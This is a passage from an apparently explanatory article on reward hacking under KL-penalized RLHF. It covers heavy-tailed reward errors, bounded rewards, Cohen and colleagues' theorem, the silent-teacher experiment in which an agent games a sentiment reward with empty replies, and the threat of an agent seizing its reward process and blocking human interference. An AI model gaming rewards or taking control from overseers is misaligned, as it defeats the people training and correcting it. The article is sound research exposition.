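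Kwa and colleagues think catastrophic Goodhart is more likely when developers cap the KL divergence or adjust β to hold it at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. They imagine a policy that can vary the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it hacks, and how extreme its hacks are. Once the average reward is high, they argue, making the hacks more extreme raises reward more than improving ordinary answers does, so optimization lowers the quality of ordinary answers to stay within the KL budget.

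As a rough example, suppose the policy hacks 1% of the time, errors follow the 1/x³ power law, and the quality of ordinary answers follows a bell curve. Halving a quality gain of one standard deviation frees about 0.375 nats of the KL budget. Making the hacks k times more extreme uses 0.03·ln k nats, so the freed nats are enough to make them about 270,000 times more extreme.

They expect the same outcome if developers apply a bounded function to the *average* reward and subtract a KL penalty. Once that function is near its maximum, the only way to improve the objective is to reduce the divergence, which pulls true utility back to the reference level. Bounding the reward of each individual answer, however, does prevent catastrophic Goodhart.

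Training also has to find the extreme answers. In the power-law example, one in a billion answers from the reference policy scores above 1,000. Ziegler and colleagues' longest runs had two million episodes, and the best of that many answers from the reference policy would typically score about 140. Training could still reach much higher scores in small steps if finding each slightly more extreme answer makes the next one easier to find.

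Kwa and colleagues tested a reward that allows such steps. They trained Pythia 1B, a small open language model, and used a reward model's score as true utility. The proxy reward was this score plus an artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. A controller adjusted the KL penalty toward a target of 0.5. Midway through training, the model still wrote reasonable text but used "the" more than usual. Later its answers filled up with the word, and the proxy reward passed one billion.

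This experiment shows that ordinary RLHF training can find extreme rewards despite a KL penalty, at least when the path to them is smooth. The test was artificial, and the researchers note that limiting individual rewards would have prevented the result. The failure was also easy to see in the text, which would not be true of a policy that hacks once in 100,000 answers.

Developers could probably catch even a rare hack by checking the rewards instead of the answers. If the model learned the hack by trial and error during training, the training log contains at least one reward far above all the others. This check would fail if the model had learned to pursue high reward in general and first used the hack after training.

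## Whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors

The proof of catastrophic Goodhart applies only when errors are heavy-tailed, so its practical importance depends on whether the reward models developers use have such errors. In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found mostly light tails. Later measurements also suggest mostly light tails, but none reaches far enough into the tail to settle the question.

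### The 2024 measurements

Nobody can observe the error directly, because that would require knowing the true utility. Kwa and colleagues therefore measured the reward itself, reasoning that a light-tailed reward usually has light-tailed error. They used a small reward model built on Pythia 1.4B and a larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. Both scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 shorter texts by Llama 7B-chat. The Llama texts matter more because the theorem is about rewards under the reference policy, and nobody would use a random token generator as a reference policy.

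The researchers checked the tails with three kinds of plot. A normal probability plot compares each score with the one expected at the same rank under a normal distribution. The points form a straight line if the scores are normally distributed, and the largest scores rise above that line if the upper tail is heavy. An exponential probability plot makes the same comparison with an exponential distribution, which is on the border between light and heavy tails. The curve flattens if the tail is light and keeps getting steeper if it is heavy.

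The third plot uses the Hill estimator, which measures how quickly a power law falls. It takes the k largest scores, divides each by the (k+1)th largest, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. If the probability of exceeding x is 1/x³, the average is about 1/3 for any k, so a plot of the estimate against k levels off. For a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the estimate is about 0.16 for scores above 2 and 0.09 for scores above 3, and it keeps shrinking as the threshold rises. A single value therefore means little unless the estimate stays close to it as k changes.

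Pythia's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for Llama's texts looked roughly normal. For Llama's texts, the exponential plot bent downward and the Hill estimate did not stabilize. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Their upper tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, the exponential plot had an outlier, and the Hill estimate stayed near 0.20 over part of its range but fluctuated over the rest. A steady 0.20 would mean a power law of 1/x⁵. Kwa and colleagues thought the Llama result was the better guide.

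### Searching for extreme scores

Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so Kwa and colleagues also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best sequence scored 2.24, while Llama's own texts averaged −0.33. But the sequence's log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. If tokens were drawn uniformly at random from Llama's vocabulary, any particular string of 133 tokens would have a log-probability of about −1,380, so the best sequence was nearly as improbable under Llama as it would be under random sampling.

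Suppose a policy gives this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. Then

KL ≈ 0.01·(1,339.70 + ln 0.01) = 13.35 nats

gain in reward ≈ 0.01·(2.24 + 0.33) = 0.026

(The paper's printed formula for the gain subtracts 0.33 instead of adding it, but the stated result is right if Llama's average is −0.33.) With the same KL divergence of 13.35 nats, a policy could answer only from the top one in 630,000 of Llama's answers, which would raise the reward far more. Under the tilt formula, a sequence with a probability of about e^−1,340 under Llama would have to score about 1,340β above ordinary answers to get half the policy's probability. That is 134 points at β = 0.1, but the best sequence scored only 2.6 points above Llama's average.

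A stronger search has since found much higher scores, which random sampling had given no sign of. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo et al., 2026) reports gibberish that a leading open reward model scored at 34 to 44 on average, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5's answers and −3.4 for random sequences.

Even so, the gibberish scored at most about 26 points above GPT-5's answers. If the gibberish were as improbable as the best sequence in the 2024 search, and the reference policy's answers scored like GPT-5's, a KL penalty would keep it rare at β = 0.1 but not at β = 0.01. High scores therefore make a reward heavy-tailed in the theorem's sense only if the reference policy produces them often enough.

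### Newer measurements

Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, sampled 5,000 answers at a time and scored them with Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer open reward model. The body of the score distribution was irregular, but the upper tail closely followed a bell curve. Both examples they plot continue partial answers to the same competition math problem, so they cover very little of what people ask language models.

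Zhang and colleagues, who classify tails by the exponent θ, also describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To study heavy tails, they created them by raising the absolute value of each proxy score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. The 8th power turns a score of 2 into 256 and a score of 3 into 6,561. These transformations don't change the ranking of answers, so best-of-N would choose the same ones. But when they trained a policy on the transformed scores with a KL penalty at β = 1, its scores from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Part of the collapse may have happened because the larger rewards outweighed the fixed penalty, not because of the shape of the tail.

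The shape of the tail may also differ between prompts. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) reports Hill estimates for 500 prompts, with 1,024 answers to each, and the estimates vary widely. However, the paper rescales rewards to between 0 and 1 and calls a tail heavy when many answers score close to the maximum. A heavy tail in that sense does not lead to catastrophic Goodhart, but the variation is still a reason not to trust a test on only a few prompts.

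Estimates of tails can also be badly wrong. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) estimated the *tail index* of toxicity scores for text from four open language models. This index is 1/a for a power law of 1/xᵃ, zero for a bell curve, and negative for a tail with a hard upper limit. Adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28 with 2,000 prompts, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. All four models seemed at first to have very heavy tails, with indexes of 0.9 to 1.2, but this was an artifact of scores that had to lie between 0 and 1. After Zhou converted the scores to log-odds, which have no such limits, the indexes in the top 1% were between −0.18 and 0.

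Kwa and colleagues avoided that artifact by using raw reward scores. Zhou considers their conclusion consistent with the corrected results, but those results support it only indirectly because they come from a toxicity classifier, not a reward model. The 2024 tests also had little data on extreme scores. The top 1% of 30,000 scores is 300 scores. Zhou's formula for the standard error, (1 + index)/√n for n scores above the threshold, then gives about 0.07 for an index of 0.2.

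### What a sample can miss

If Llama produced some badly overrated answer once in a million tries, a sample of 16,000 texts would have only a 1.6% chance of including it. The policies in the proof can rely on even rarer answers, such as the one-in-a-billion answers in the power-law example.

A tail index of zero doesn't rule out heavy tails either. If the probability of exceeding t falls as exp(−√t), the index is zero, but the tail is heavy and the proof still works. Telling this tail apart from a light one requires scores far above the bulk of the sample.

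Errors can be heavy-tailed even when the reward is light-tailed. The reward U is the sum of true utility V and error X, so very large values of V and X with opposite signs can cancel. Kwa and colleagues consider this possible but unusual. It seems less unusual if true utility includes rare disasters that a reward model fails to recognize. Suppose an answer has a true utility of −1,000 and the reward model gives it an ordinary score of 1. The error is then 1,001, but the distribution of scores doesn't show it. Because the score is ordinary, training wouldn't particularly favor this answer or discourage it.

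### Bounded rewards and clipping

Any finite set of texts has a highest score, but this limit gives little protection if it is far above the other scores. In LawrenceC's example, one odd sentence has a reward of 100,000, and a million ordinary ones score at most 100. The odd sentence becomes more probable than all the ordinary ones combined once β falls below 100,000/ln(10⁶), or about 7,200. Its probability rises from 2% at β = 10,000 to 99.8% at β = 5,000, while the average reward of the ordinary sentences rises only from 50.1 to 50.2. Raising that average to 90 would require lowering β to about 10.

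Clipping, which replaces every reward above a cap with the cap, solves the problem in this example. With a cap of 100 and β = 10, the odd sentence ties with the best ordinary ones. The policy produces it about once in 100,000 samples, and the average reward reaches 90. The cap must be fairly close to the ordinary scores, because at this β the policy would still produce the odd sentence more than half the time with any cap above about 215.

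Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested several ways to limit rewards while training Gemma2-2B. Capping the reward at a fixed value and raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 each reduced reward hacking. Their preferred method replaces the reward with the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the answer to one from the reference model, so the reward cannot exceed 1.

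They compared the trained models with the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions. They used another language model as the judge and adjusted for answer length. A score of 50% would mean no change from the starting model.

| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting model |
| --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running average | 0.0% |
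| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Probability of beating a reference answer | 70.8% |

The clipping in the second row probably failed because its limits depend on the policy's average reward, so the cap rises as the policy finds higher rewards. These results support bounding rewards but aren't evidence that the original rewards were heavy-tailed. Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit of bounding to steadier training of the critic, a network that predicts future rewards in PPO. The benefit was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic.

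Clipping also discards information when the true payoffs are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which can make or lose huge sums. Suppose one strategy earns $1 million 99% of the time and loses $200 million otherwise, while another always earns $500,000. The first loses about $1 million on average. But if developers clip rewards to between −$1 million and $1 million, it appears to earn $980,000 on average, and training will favor it. Clipping does less harm when the reward was already a rough proxy. For example, researchers who train agents on Atari games commonly clip each change in score to between −1 and 1.

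### Overoptimization with light tails

If reward models have light-tailed errors, the fall in gold scores that Gao and colleagues found needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues favor dependence between error and true utility. They also mention that better searches might find heavy tails in open reward models, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors even if the open ones do not.

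The 0.1% win rate in the table is evidence that the reward model's errors depend on true utility, because if they were independent, favoring high scores couldn't lower average true utility. Unstable training may have contributed, but heavy tails alone would not explain a rate this low.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show how dependence can cause this pattern with nothing but bell curves. They consider problems with right and wrong answers, where right answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more. Best-of-N at first picks more right answers as N grows. Eventually the highest-scoring wrong answer overtakes the highest-scoring right one, and accuracy falls toward zero. They estimate that the two are level at about

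N = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

where μ_c and μ_w are the average scores of correct and wrong answers, and σ_c and σ_w are their standard deviations. With averages of 1.5 and 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, this gives N = 90.

The same thing happens under a KL penalty. For bell curves, the tilt formula adds

(μ_c − μ_w)/β − (σ_w² − σ_c²)/(2β²)

to the log odds of a correct answer. If half of the reference policy's answers are correct, the numbers above give an accuracy of 71% at β = 0.83, 50% at β = 0.42, and 2% at β = 0.25. With equal standard deviations, the second term would vanish and accuracy would keep rising as β fell.

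Yano and colleagues propose stopping best-of-N before the crossover. Since developers usually don't know which answers are right, their method fits two bell curves to the scores and assumes that the one with the higher average belongs to the correct answers. That assumption fails if the reward model scores wrong answers higher on average.

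## When the reference model only imitates the trusted policy

A KL penalty can also fail when the reward is bounded. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose total utility always lies between 0 and 1, so no behavior can earn an enormous score by mistake. The penalty can still fail because the reference policy only predicts what trustworthy people do, and a policy can stay close to that imitator while doing things no person would do. This matters more when an agent meets new situations. It hardly mattered in Diplomacy, because human games covered most of the situations that come up.

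### Close to the imitator, far from the person

Suppose a person who has to choose heads or tails always chooses tails. After watching for a while, an imitator might give tails a probability of 99% and heads 1%. If τ is the trusted policy (the person) and π₀ is the imitator, then KL(τ‖π₀) is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats, so the imitator is very close to the person by this measure. If the trained policy π copies the imitator exactly, its KL penalty is zero. But KL(π‖τ) is infinite, because π chooses heads 1% of the time and the person never does.

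Proposition 1 in the paper generalizes this coin example. The trained policy's divergence from the person can be infinite no matter how close both are to the imitator. Ordinary distances are different, since two towns that are each within a mile of a third are at most two miles apart.

The problem is that imitation training and the KL penalty use KL in opposite directions. Training a model to predict human behavior minimizes KL(τ‖π₀), which hardly penalizes the model for leaving a little probability on something people never do. The KL penalty on the trained policy depends on those small probabilities.

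More data only slowly reduces the probability an imitator gives to actions it has never seen, even in the simple case of a coin flip. If the imitator initially considers every bias of the coin equally likely and then sees n tails in a row, it gives heads a probability of 1/(n + 2). After a million tails, a policy that chooses heads on the next flip has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the imitator. Each tenfold increase in data adds only 2.3 nats.

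### A new situation

In the coin example, the imitator at least has relevant data. It has none in a situation nobody has been in before, and the paper's Theorem 1 shows how an optimizer can exploit that.

The imitator in the theorem is an idealized predictor called Solomonoff induction. It assigns a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ) to every computer program that could be generating the human actions, where ℓ is the program's length in bits, and updates these weights by Bayes' rule as data come in. The Kolmogorov complexity, K, of something is the length of the shortest program that computes or recognizes it.

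Let E be an event that has never happened. One of the paper's examples is that the agent's next action will probably send an email to the White House. The proof goes as follows.

1. Take any program that the imitator considers as a model of people. Build a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens, and from then on acts to get a high proxy reward U.
2. The twin needs extra code to recognize E, compute U and search for a good policy. If this adds Δ bits, the twin's prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
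3. Since E has never happened, the original and the twin have predicted every past action equally well. No evidence so far can separate them, so the ratio of their weights hasn't changed.
4. Every program has a twin like this. When E first happens, the twins together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight, so the imitator gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it.

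The density ratio between the reward-seeking policy and the imitator is therefore never above 2^Δ, which gives

KL(π‖π₀) ≤ Δ·ln 2 nats, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(u) + d

The constant d covers the code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few if statements. (In the preprint, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) divide by ln 2 instead of multiplying, which is also a valid bound but about twice as loose.) The number u determines when the search stops. It is the target reward multiplied by the probability that the imitator's model assigns to the history so far. Describing u exactly could take a very long program, but a rough value is enough. Rounding u down to a power of two still secures at least half of the best achievable reward, and describing that power takes about 50 bits for a history with a probability of 2 to the minus one trillion.

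Δ doesn't depend on how the humans behaved, so the same bound applies whether the imitator was trained on very careful people or reckless ones. The bound also covers all of the agent's later actions together, so the policy can keep maximizing reward indefinitely after the switch. The agent can also delay the switch, copying the imitator with no KL penalty until a simple unprecedented event occurs.

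The theorem shows that a high-reward policy is available within a modest budget. This is dangerous only if near-maximal proxy reward is bad. Cohen and colleagues have in mind a real-world agent that could get the highest reward permanently by taking control of the process that sets its reward and stopping people from interfering. If the agent is clever enough to see this and no safe strategy does nearly as well, any optimizer that finds the best policy within the budget will do something unsafe. The theorem would be much less worrying if some harmless strategy could also earn close to the maximum.

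It's also unclear how large Δ is, because the paper doesn't estimate d. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the bound would be 693 nats. Spread over a million actions, that is less than a thousandth of a nat per action, but the total is far more than the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for a short text. Ten nats is about 14 bits, which is probably too little to specify a search program in any ordinary programming language. So the theorem doesn't prove that budgets of this size fail, though a simpler kind of bad behavior could still fit within them.

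### Why more data helps so slowly

Under the theorem, training the imitator on more human data can justify a larger KL budget only by raising K(E). K(E) rises as the record of human behavior grows, because more of the simple events have already happened and those that haven't take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest new thing that happened to you last month with the simplest new thing that happened in your second month of life.

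But K(E) grows extremely slowly, because the passing of time alone produces simple new events. After a trillion actions, the agent can wait for action number 2⁴⁰, which is coming up soon and takes about 10 bits to specify. After a trillion trillion actions, it can wait for number 2⁸⁰. Squaring the amount of data has added between one and two bits, or about 1 nat. Proposition 2 is the general claim that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm. The simplest event may be very far off, but the next power of two is never further away than the number of actions the agent has already taken.

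Counting to a power of two is an artificial trigger, and a real model would be unlikely to give it special weight. The paper's practical analogy is self-driving cars, whose developers have enormous datasets but still encounter road conditions that aren't in them.

### No heavy tail needed

Capping the reward for each answer prevents the failure that Kwa and colleagues describe, but Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds even with this cap. In their setting, the policy needs a moderate amount of KL to achieve high reward, instead of almost none, but the imitator's uncertainty keeps that amount from growing with the agent's lifetime.

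The light-tail guarantee doesn't help at this KL divergence. If true utility lies between 0 and 1, its scale σ is at most 0.5, so the guarantee limits the fall in average true utility to 0.5·√(2·KL). This limit reaches 1, the full range of true utility, at 2 nats.

A strong enough penalty can still block the switch. If the switch adds 693 nats of KL divergence, the penalty is 693β. At β = 0.01 that is almost 7, more than the policy could gain from a utility that can't exceed 1. At β = 0.001, a gain of 0.7 would be enough to outweigh it. In practice, however, rewards usually add up over an episode and aren't rescaled to a maximum of 1. The switch then adds to the penalty only once, while the gain grows with the length of the episode, so any fixed β is too weak if the episode is long enough.

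### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with the base version of Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight language model trained only to predict text. In a conversation between a teacher and a student, the agent wrote the teacher's lines and Mixtral wrote the student's. Mixtral was also the reference policy for the teacher. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

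The reward is a plausible proxy close to ordinary behavior, since a teacher whose students respond cheerfully is probably doing something right.

The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but couldn't find a strength that worked. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer made a difference, and when they raised the penalty enough to stop this, the agent didn't learn at all. So they built a hard KL budget into the policy instead. For each token, the network outputs the share of the remaining budget to use, and the program mixes the network's probabilities with Mixtral's until the divergence matches that share. It then subtracts the log-ratio of the token the agent produced from the remaining budget. The total budget rose gradually from zero to either 10 or 20 nats during the first half of training.

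With 20 nats of KL divergence, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then gave empty replies too, and the classifier scored each one as neutral, which earned 0.5. Each reward was small, but empty replies are short, so many fit into 256 tokens. The agent also switched from double to single spacing between lines to fit in more.

Most of the divergence came at the start. The first few empty lines were unlikely under Mixtral, but after several in a row, Mixtral predicted more of the same, so staying silent added very little divergence. The policy in the proof of Theorem 1 also diverges a lot at the switch and little after it. With 10 nats, the agent couldn't make the change in spacing or guarantee empty replies, but it used nearly all 10 to move the conversation toward silence and partly succeeded.

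GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the more heavily optimized teacher, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Chosen as better | Chosen as more complex or unpredictable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 nats against the reference model | 11.3% ± 3.6% | 4.0% ± 2.2% |
| 10 nats against the reference model | 15.3% ± 4.1% | 29.0% ± 5.1% |
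| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% ± 4.3% | 14.3% ± 4.0% |

Both optimized teachers were clearly worse than the model they started from, and the one with the larger budget was worse than the other. These figures come from agents that had learned to exploit the reward. The researchers ran three agents at 20 nats and four at 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others.

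Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly stays silent after remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." That rarity corresponds to 10 nats. If they're right, the agent was within 10 nats of the imitator but more than 10 nats from the people the imitator copies, which is the gap in Proposition 1.

This estimate is a guess, and another possible explanation is that Mixtral imitates web text rather than teachers. Web text contains blank worksheets and badly scraped transcripts, where one empty line often follows another, so some of the silence may be an accurate imitation of bad data. The result is equally bad for a developer, but the cause would be more that the reference policy learned from the wrong source than that a careful predictor couldn't rule something out.

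### Total KL and KL per token

The researchers then retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets. Although this halved the average divergence per token, the share of empty teacher lines stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20 nats, because once a conversation has gone silent, a longer episode contains more silence.

A low average KL per token can be misleading. Ten nats over 256 tokens and 20 nats over 512 both average 0.039 nats per token, but 20 nats is enough to allow a switch in behavior that 10 nats doesn't fully allow. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think about the total. If an agent writes 10,000 tokens in one task, an average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 100 nats, which is enough for the agent to follow a plan that the reference model would produce once in 10⁴³ tries.

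### How much the theory says about real models

Solomonoff induction can't be computed, and no language model is a Bayesian mixture over all programs. Cohen and colleagues answer that Solomonoff induction is a formal model of extremely careful and open-minded prediction, so its failure should make us wary as real systems become more careful and open-minded. They also cite an argument by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that neural networks generalize well because they roughly share Solomonoff induction's preference for short programs. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites several more recent studies that support the comparison. But we can't infer from a shared preference for simplicity how much probability a particular network gives to a strategy it has never seen.

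The experiment shows that a predictive model can give a simple behavior enough probability for an RL agent to find and amplify it, even when people would rarely choose that behavior. It doesn't test the claim that policies with near-maximal reward are simple *because* they maximize reward, since silence just happens to be both simple and high-scoring. The researchers acknowledge this, and add that both Mixtral and their training process were too weak to show the predicted failure in full. They also didn't vary the amount of training data, so the slow improvement in Proposition 2 remains theoretical.

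One reader of the paper argued that if an agent can work out what earns reward in a new situation, it can probably also work out what normal behavior would look like there. The reply was that reward generalizes further than behavior, since we can recognize that a chess game is won or that malaria is cured even if no person would have taken the steps that led there. This seems right to me for goals with clear outcomes. But people want superhuman agents because they could reach such goals by steps no person would take, so a penalty that blocked all such steps would make the agents much less useful.

 

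Another reader compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, in which tiny pixel changes fool a classifier, and suggested checking behavior at several scales. A conversation that looks acceptable token by token may look very odd in a one-line summary, such as "the teacher never speaks". Penalizing the KL divergence between summaries could then catch it. This can't work if the summaries come from the same reference model, because summarizing two sets of texts never increases the divergence between them. If the silent conversations are within 10 nats of Mixtral's, so are their summaries. The idea could work with a separate model that predicts more accurately how conversations usually go. If that model gave silent teachers a probability of one in a billion, an always-silent policy would be 20.7 nats away from it. Nobody in the discussion had tested this.

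### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator rather than replacing KL divergence. They show that a limit on total variation distance, which measures how much probability moves but ignores where it goes, would be worse. Under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are the ones with the highest expected proxy reward, even if the reference policy perfectly copies a trusted person and gives those actions zero probability. Capping the density ratio, as a quantilizer does, also fails to address the gap between the imitator and the trusted policy, because the cap is still relative to the imitator.

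The design comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The imitator keeps a set of models of the person, weights each by how plausible it is given the data, and ranks them by weight. It considers only models whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. When the models assign different probabilities, these minimums add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person to act instead.

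In the coin example, suppose the serious models are "always tails" and "tails 99% of the time". The lowest probability that either model gives heads is 0, and the lowest that either gives tails is 0.99, so this imitator chooses tails 99% of the time and asks for help the other 1%. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the two models and sometimes choose heads.

The guarantee follows in two steps. If the true model of the person is among the candidates with prior weight w, and α is less than δ·w, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true model stays in the serious set forever. As long as it does, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. A smaller reference probability means a larger log-ratio, so

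KL(π‖pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(π‖τ)

for every policy π. A budget measured from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same budget measured from the person. If the person would never do something, the imitator gives it zero probability, and no policy with a finite divergence can do it. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

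*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* includes a small simulation of a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator had about half a million candidate models and used an α of 10⁻¹⁴. After 1,000 steps, the most plausible model gave one recommendation a probability of 0.22, but another sufficiently plausible model gave it 0.11, so the imitator used 0.11. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked the travel agent for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client ever quit. Three-eighths of the steps included a client request, so the travel agent had to handle about 4% of the requests.

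### What the repair costs

The imitator's requests become rarer over time, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is finite over an infinite future. But their limit on this sum is very loose. It grows with 1/α³ and 1/w, and since α has to be smaller than w, it grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴. For the travel agent, the limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which would allow the imitator to ask at every step. The simulation's results were far better than the theorem guarantees, but its world was tiny and the true model was one of the candidates.

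That last condition is hard to meet with real people, because no set of models is likely to contain an exact description of a human. Developers also have to choose α without knowing w. If α is too large, the imitator may drop the true model and lose the guarantee. If it is too small, the imitator keeps so many models that it rarely acts by itself.

Nobody knows how to build a good approximation for language models. A group of separately trained models could stand in for the serious set, with the lowest probability any of them assigns used as the reference. Cohen and colleagues call this a possible step in the right direction but are reluctant to endorse it where catastrophes are possible, because all the models might share a blind spot. A policy that can't find any action within its budget must also be able to stop and wait for a person, which is awkward for a system that works quickly or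 at night. The guarantee blocks bad behavior, but it blocks good behavior that people would never think of just as firmly. The researchers aim for performance that is "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman", and say they have no route to the best possible performance.

Ebtekar and Cohen have since proposed a design that drops the KL budget and has the agent ask for help when something novel happens. The agent normally maximizes reward. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's world model allows for a very bad reward of −L. In a familiar situation, long experience makes −L seem unlikely. When something simple and unprecedented happens, the reasoning in Theorem 1 applies, except that the twin programs now predict −L from that point on. If these programs have a combined probability p, the agent's expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)·p. A trusted mentor takes over when the expected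 value falls to −1 or below. With L = 999, a probability of 0.2% is enough to trigger this handover.

They prove that the optimizing part of the agent will never be the first to cause an event E if L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), where C is a constant. The agent also learns to do about as well as its best mentor, while asking for help less and less often. But each extra bit in the description of E doubles the required L, and their limit on how often the agent defers for safety grows in proportion to L. For an event that takes 100 bits to describe, L has to be above 10³⁰, which makes the limit too large to be useful in practice. The ideal agent is also uncomputable, and it can't distinguish harmless novelties from dangerous ones. It might also build a successor without the same restriction, and a mentor who took over later might be unable to stop that successor.

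## Penalties that charge more than KL for rare behavior

KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the density ratio, so a policy can reach extreme rewards with almost no KL penalty when reward errors are heavy-tailed. Some researchers keep the reference policy but replace KL with a penalty that grows with the density ratio itself.

### Chi-squared divergence

The best-known measure of this kind is the chi-squared divergence:

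χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y)·( π(y)/π₀(y) − 1 )

The chi-squared divergence is the average density ratio of the trained policy to the reference policy, taken over the trained policy's outputs, minus 1. It equals zero when the two policies match. If the reference policy answers "yes" 90% of the time and "no" otherwise, a trained policy that gives each answer half the time has a divergence of 1.78, and one that always answers "no" has a divergence of 9.

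In the power-law example from the proof about heavy tails, raising the threshold from 1,000 to one million lowers the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats but raises the chi-squared divergence from about 100,000 to 100 million. The policy gives extreme answers 1,000 times less often, but their density ratio is a million times higher, so the average ratio grows by a factor of 1,000.

Every policy with a large gain in reward has to accept a large chi-squared divergence, because

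E[U] under π − E[U] under π₀ ≤ σ·√χ²

where σ is the standard deviation of U under the reference policy. The gain on the left is the reference policy's average of (density ratio − 1) times (U − average U). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares, which here are √χ² and σ. The reward only needs a finite variance, so the inequality covers many heavy-tailed rewards. In the power-law example the variance is 0.75, and raising the average reward by 15 takes a chi-squared divergence of at least 300.

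The inequality also limits how far true utility can fall if σ is replaced by the standard deviation of V. A KL budget of 1 nat allowed the one-in-a-billion disaster in one answer in 17. The quantilizer with a KL divergence of 1 nat has a chi-squared divergence of 1.72, and a chi-squared budget of that size limits the disaster to about one answer in 24,000. That is still far above the quantilizer's own limit of 2.7 in a billion.

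### The best policy under a chi-squared limit

Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by an exponential function of its reward U. Zhang and colleagues show that under a chi-squared limit, the best policy drops answers whose reward is not above some threshold t, multiplies the probabilities of the rest by U − t, and rescales them to sum to one.

In the invented example with an ordinary answer (U = 1), a good answer (U = 2) and a hack (U = 5), a threshold of 1 removes the ordinary answer. The good answer's weight is 0.39 × 1 and the hack's is 0.01 × 4, so they get 90.7% and 9.3% of the probability. Average true utility rises from 1.38 to 1.81, with a KL divergence of 0.97 nats. At almost the same KL divergence, the policy with the highest proxy reward gave the hack 33% of the probability and lowered average true utility to 1.12.

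Under the linear formula, the hack's share also grows less as its score rises. If the score goes from 5 to 10 and the penalty's strength stays the same, the hack's share rises from 9% to 21% under the chi-squared penalty and from 33% to 99% under the KL penalty.

The difference is much larger for very rare answers. With the threshold at one million in the power-law example, extreme answers earn about 1.5 million points on average, and each has a density ratio of 10 trillion. Whenever training samples such an answer, a KL penalty subtracts about 30β from its reward, while a chi-squared penalty subtracts at least 10 trillion times β.

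### Proxies that correlate with true utility

A limit on proxy reward gives little information about whether training improves true utility. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) addresses this by starting from why developers choose a proxy. In ordinary traffic, for example, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. The paper therefore defines a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation r with the true reward under the reference policy. The two rewards can differ by any amount in situations that the reference policy rarely reaches.

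They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. A policy that merely fails to improve on the reference doesn't meet this definition, though it would count as catastrophic Goodhart.

Let g be the rise in average proxy reward, measured in standard deviations of U under the reference policy, and let h be the same for true utility. Their main theorem is

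h ≥ (1/r)·( g − √((1 − r²)·χ²) )

To prove the theorem, we shift and rescale U and V to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Then U − rV has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality above, its mean under the trained policy is at most √((1 − r²)·χ²). That mean is g − r·h, and rearranging gives the result.

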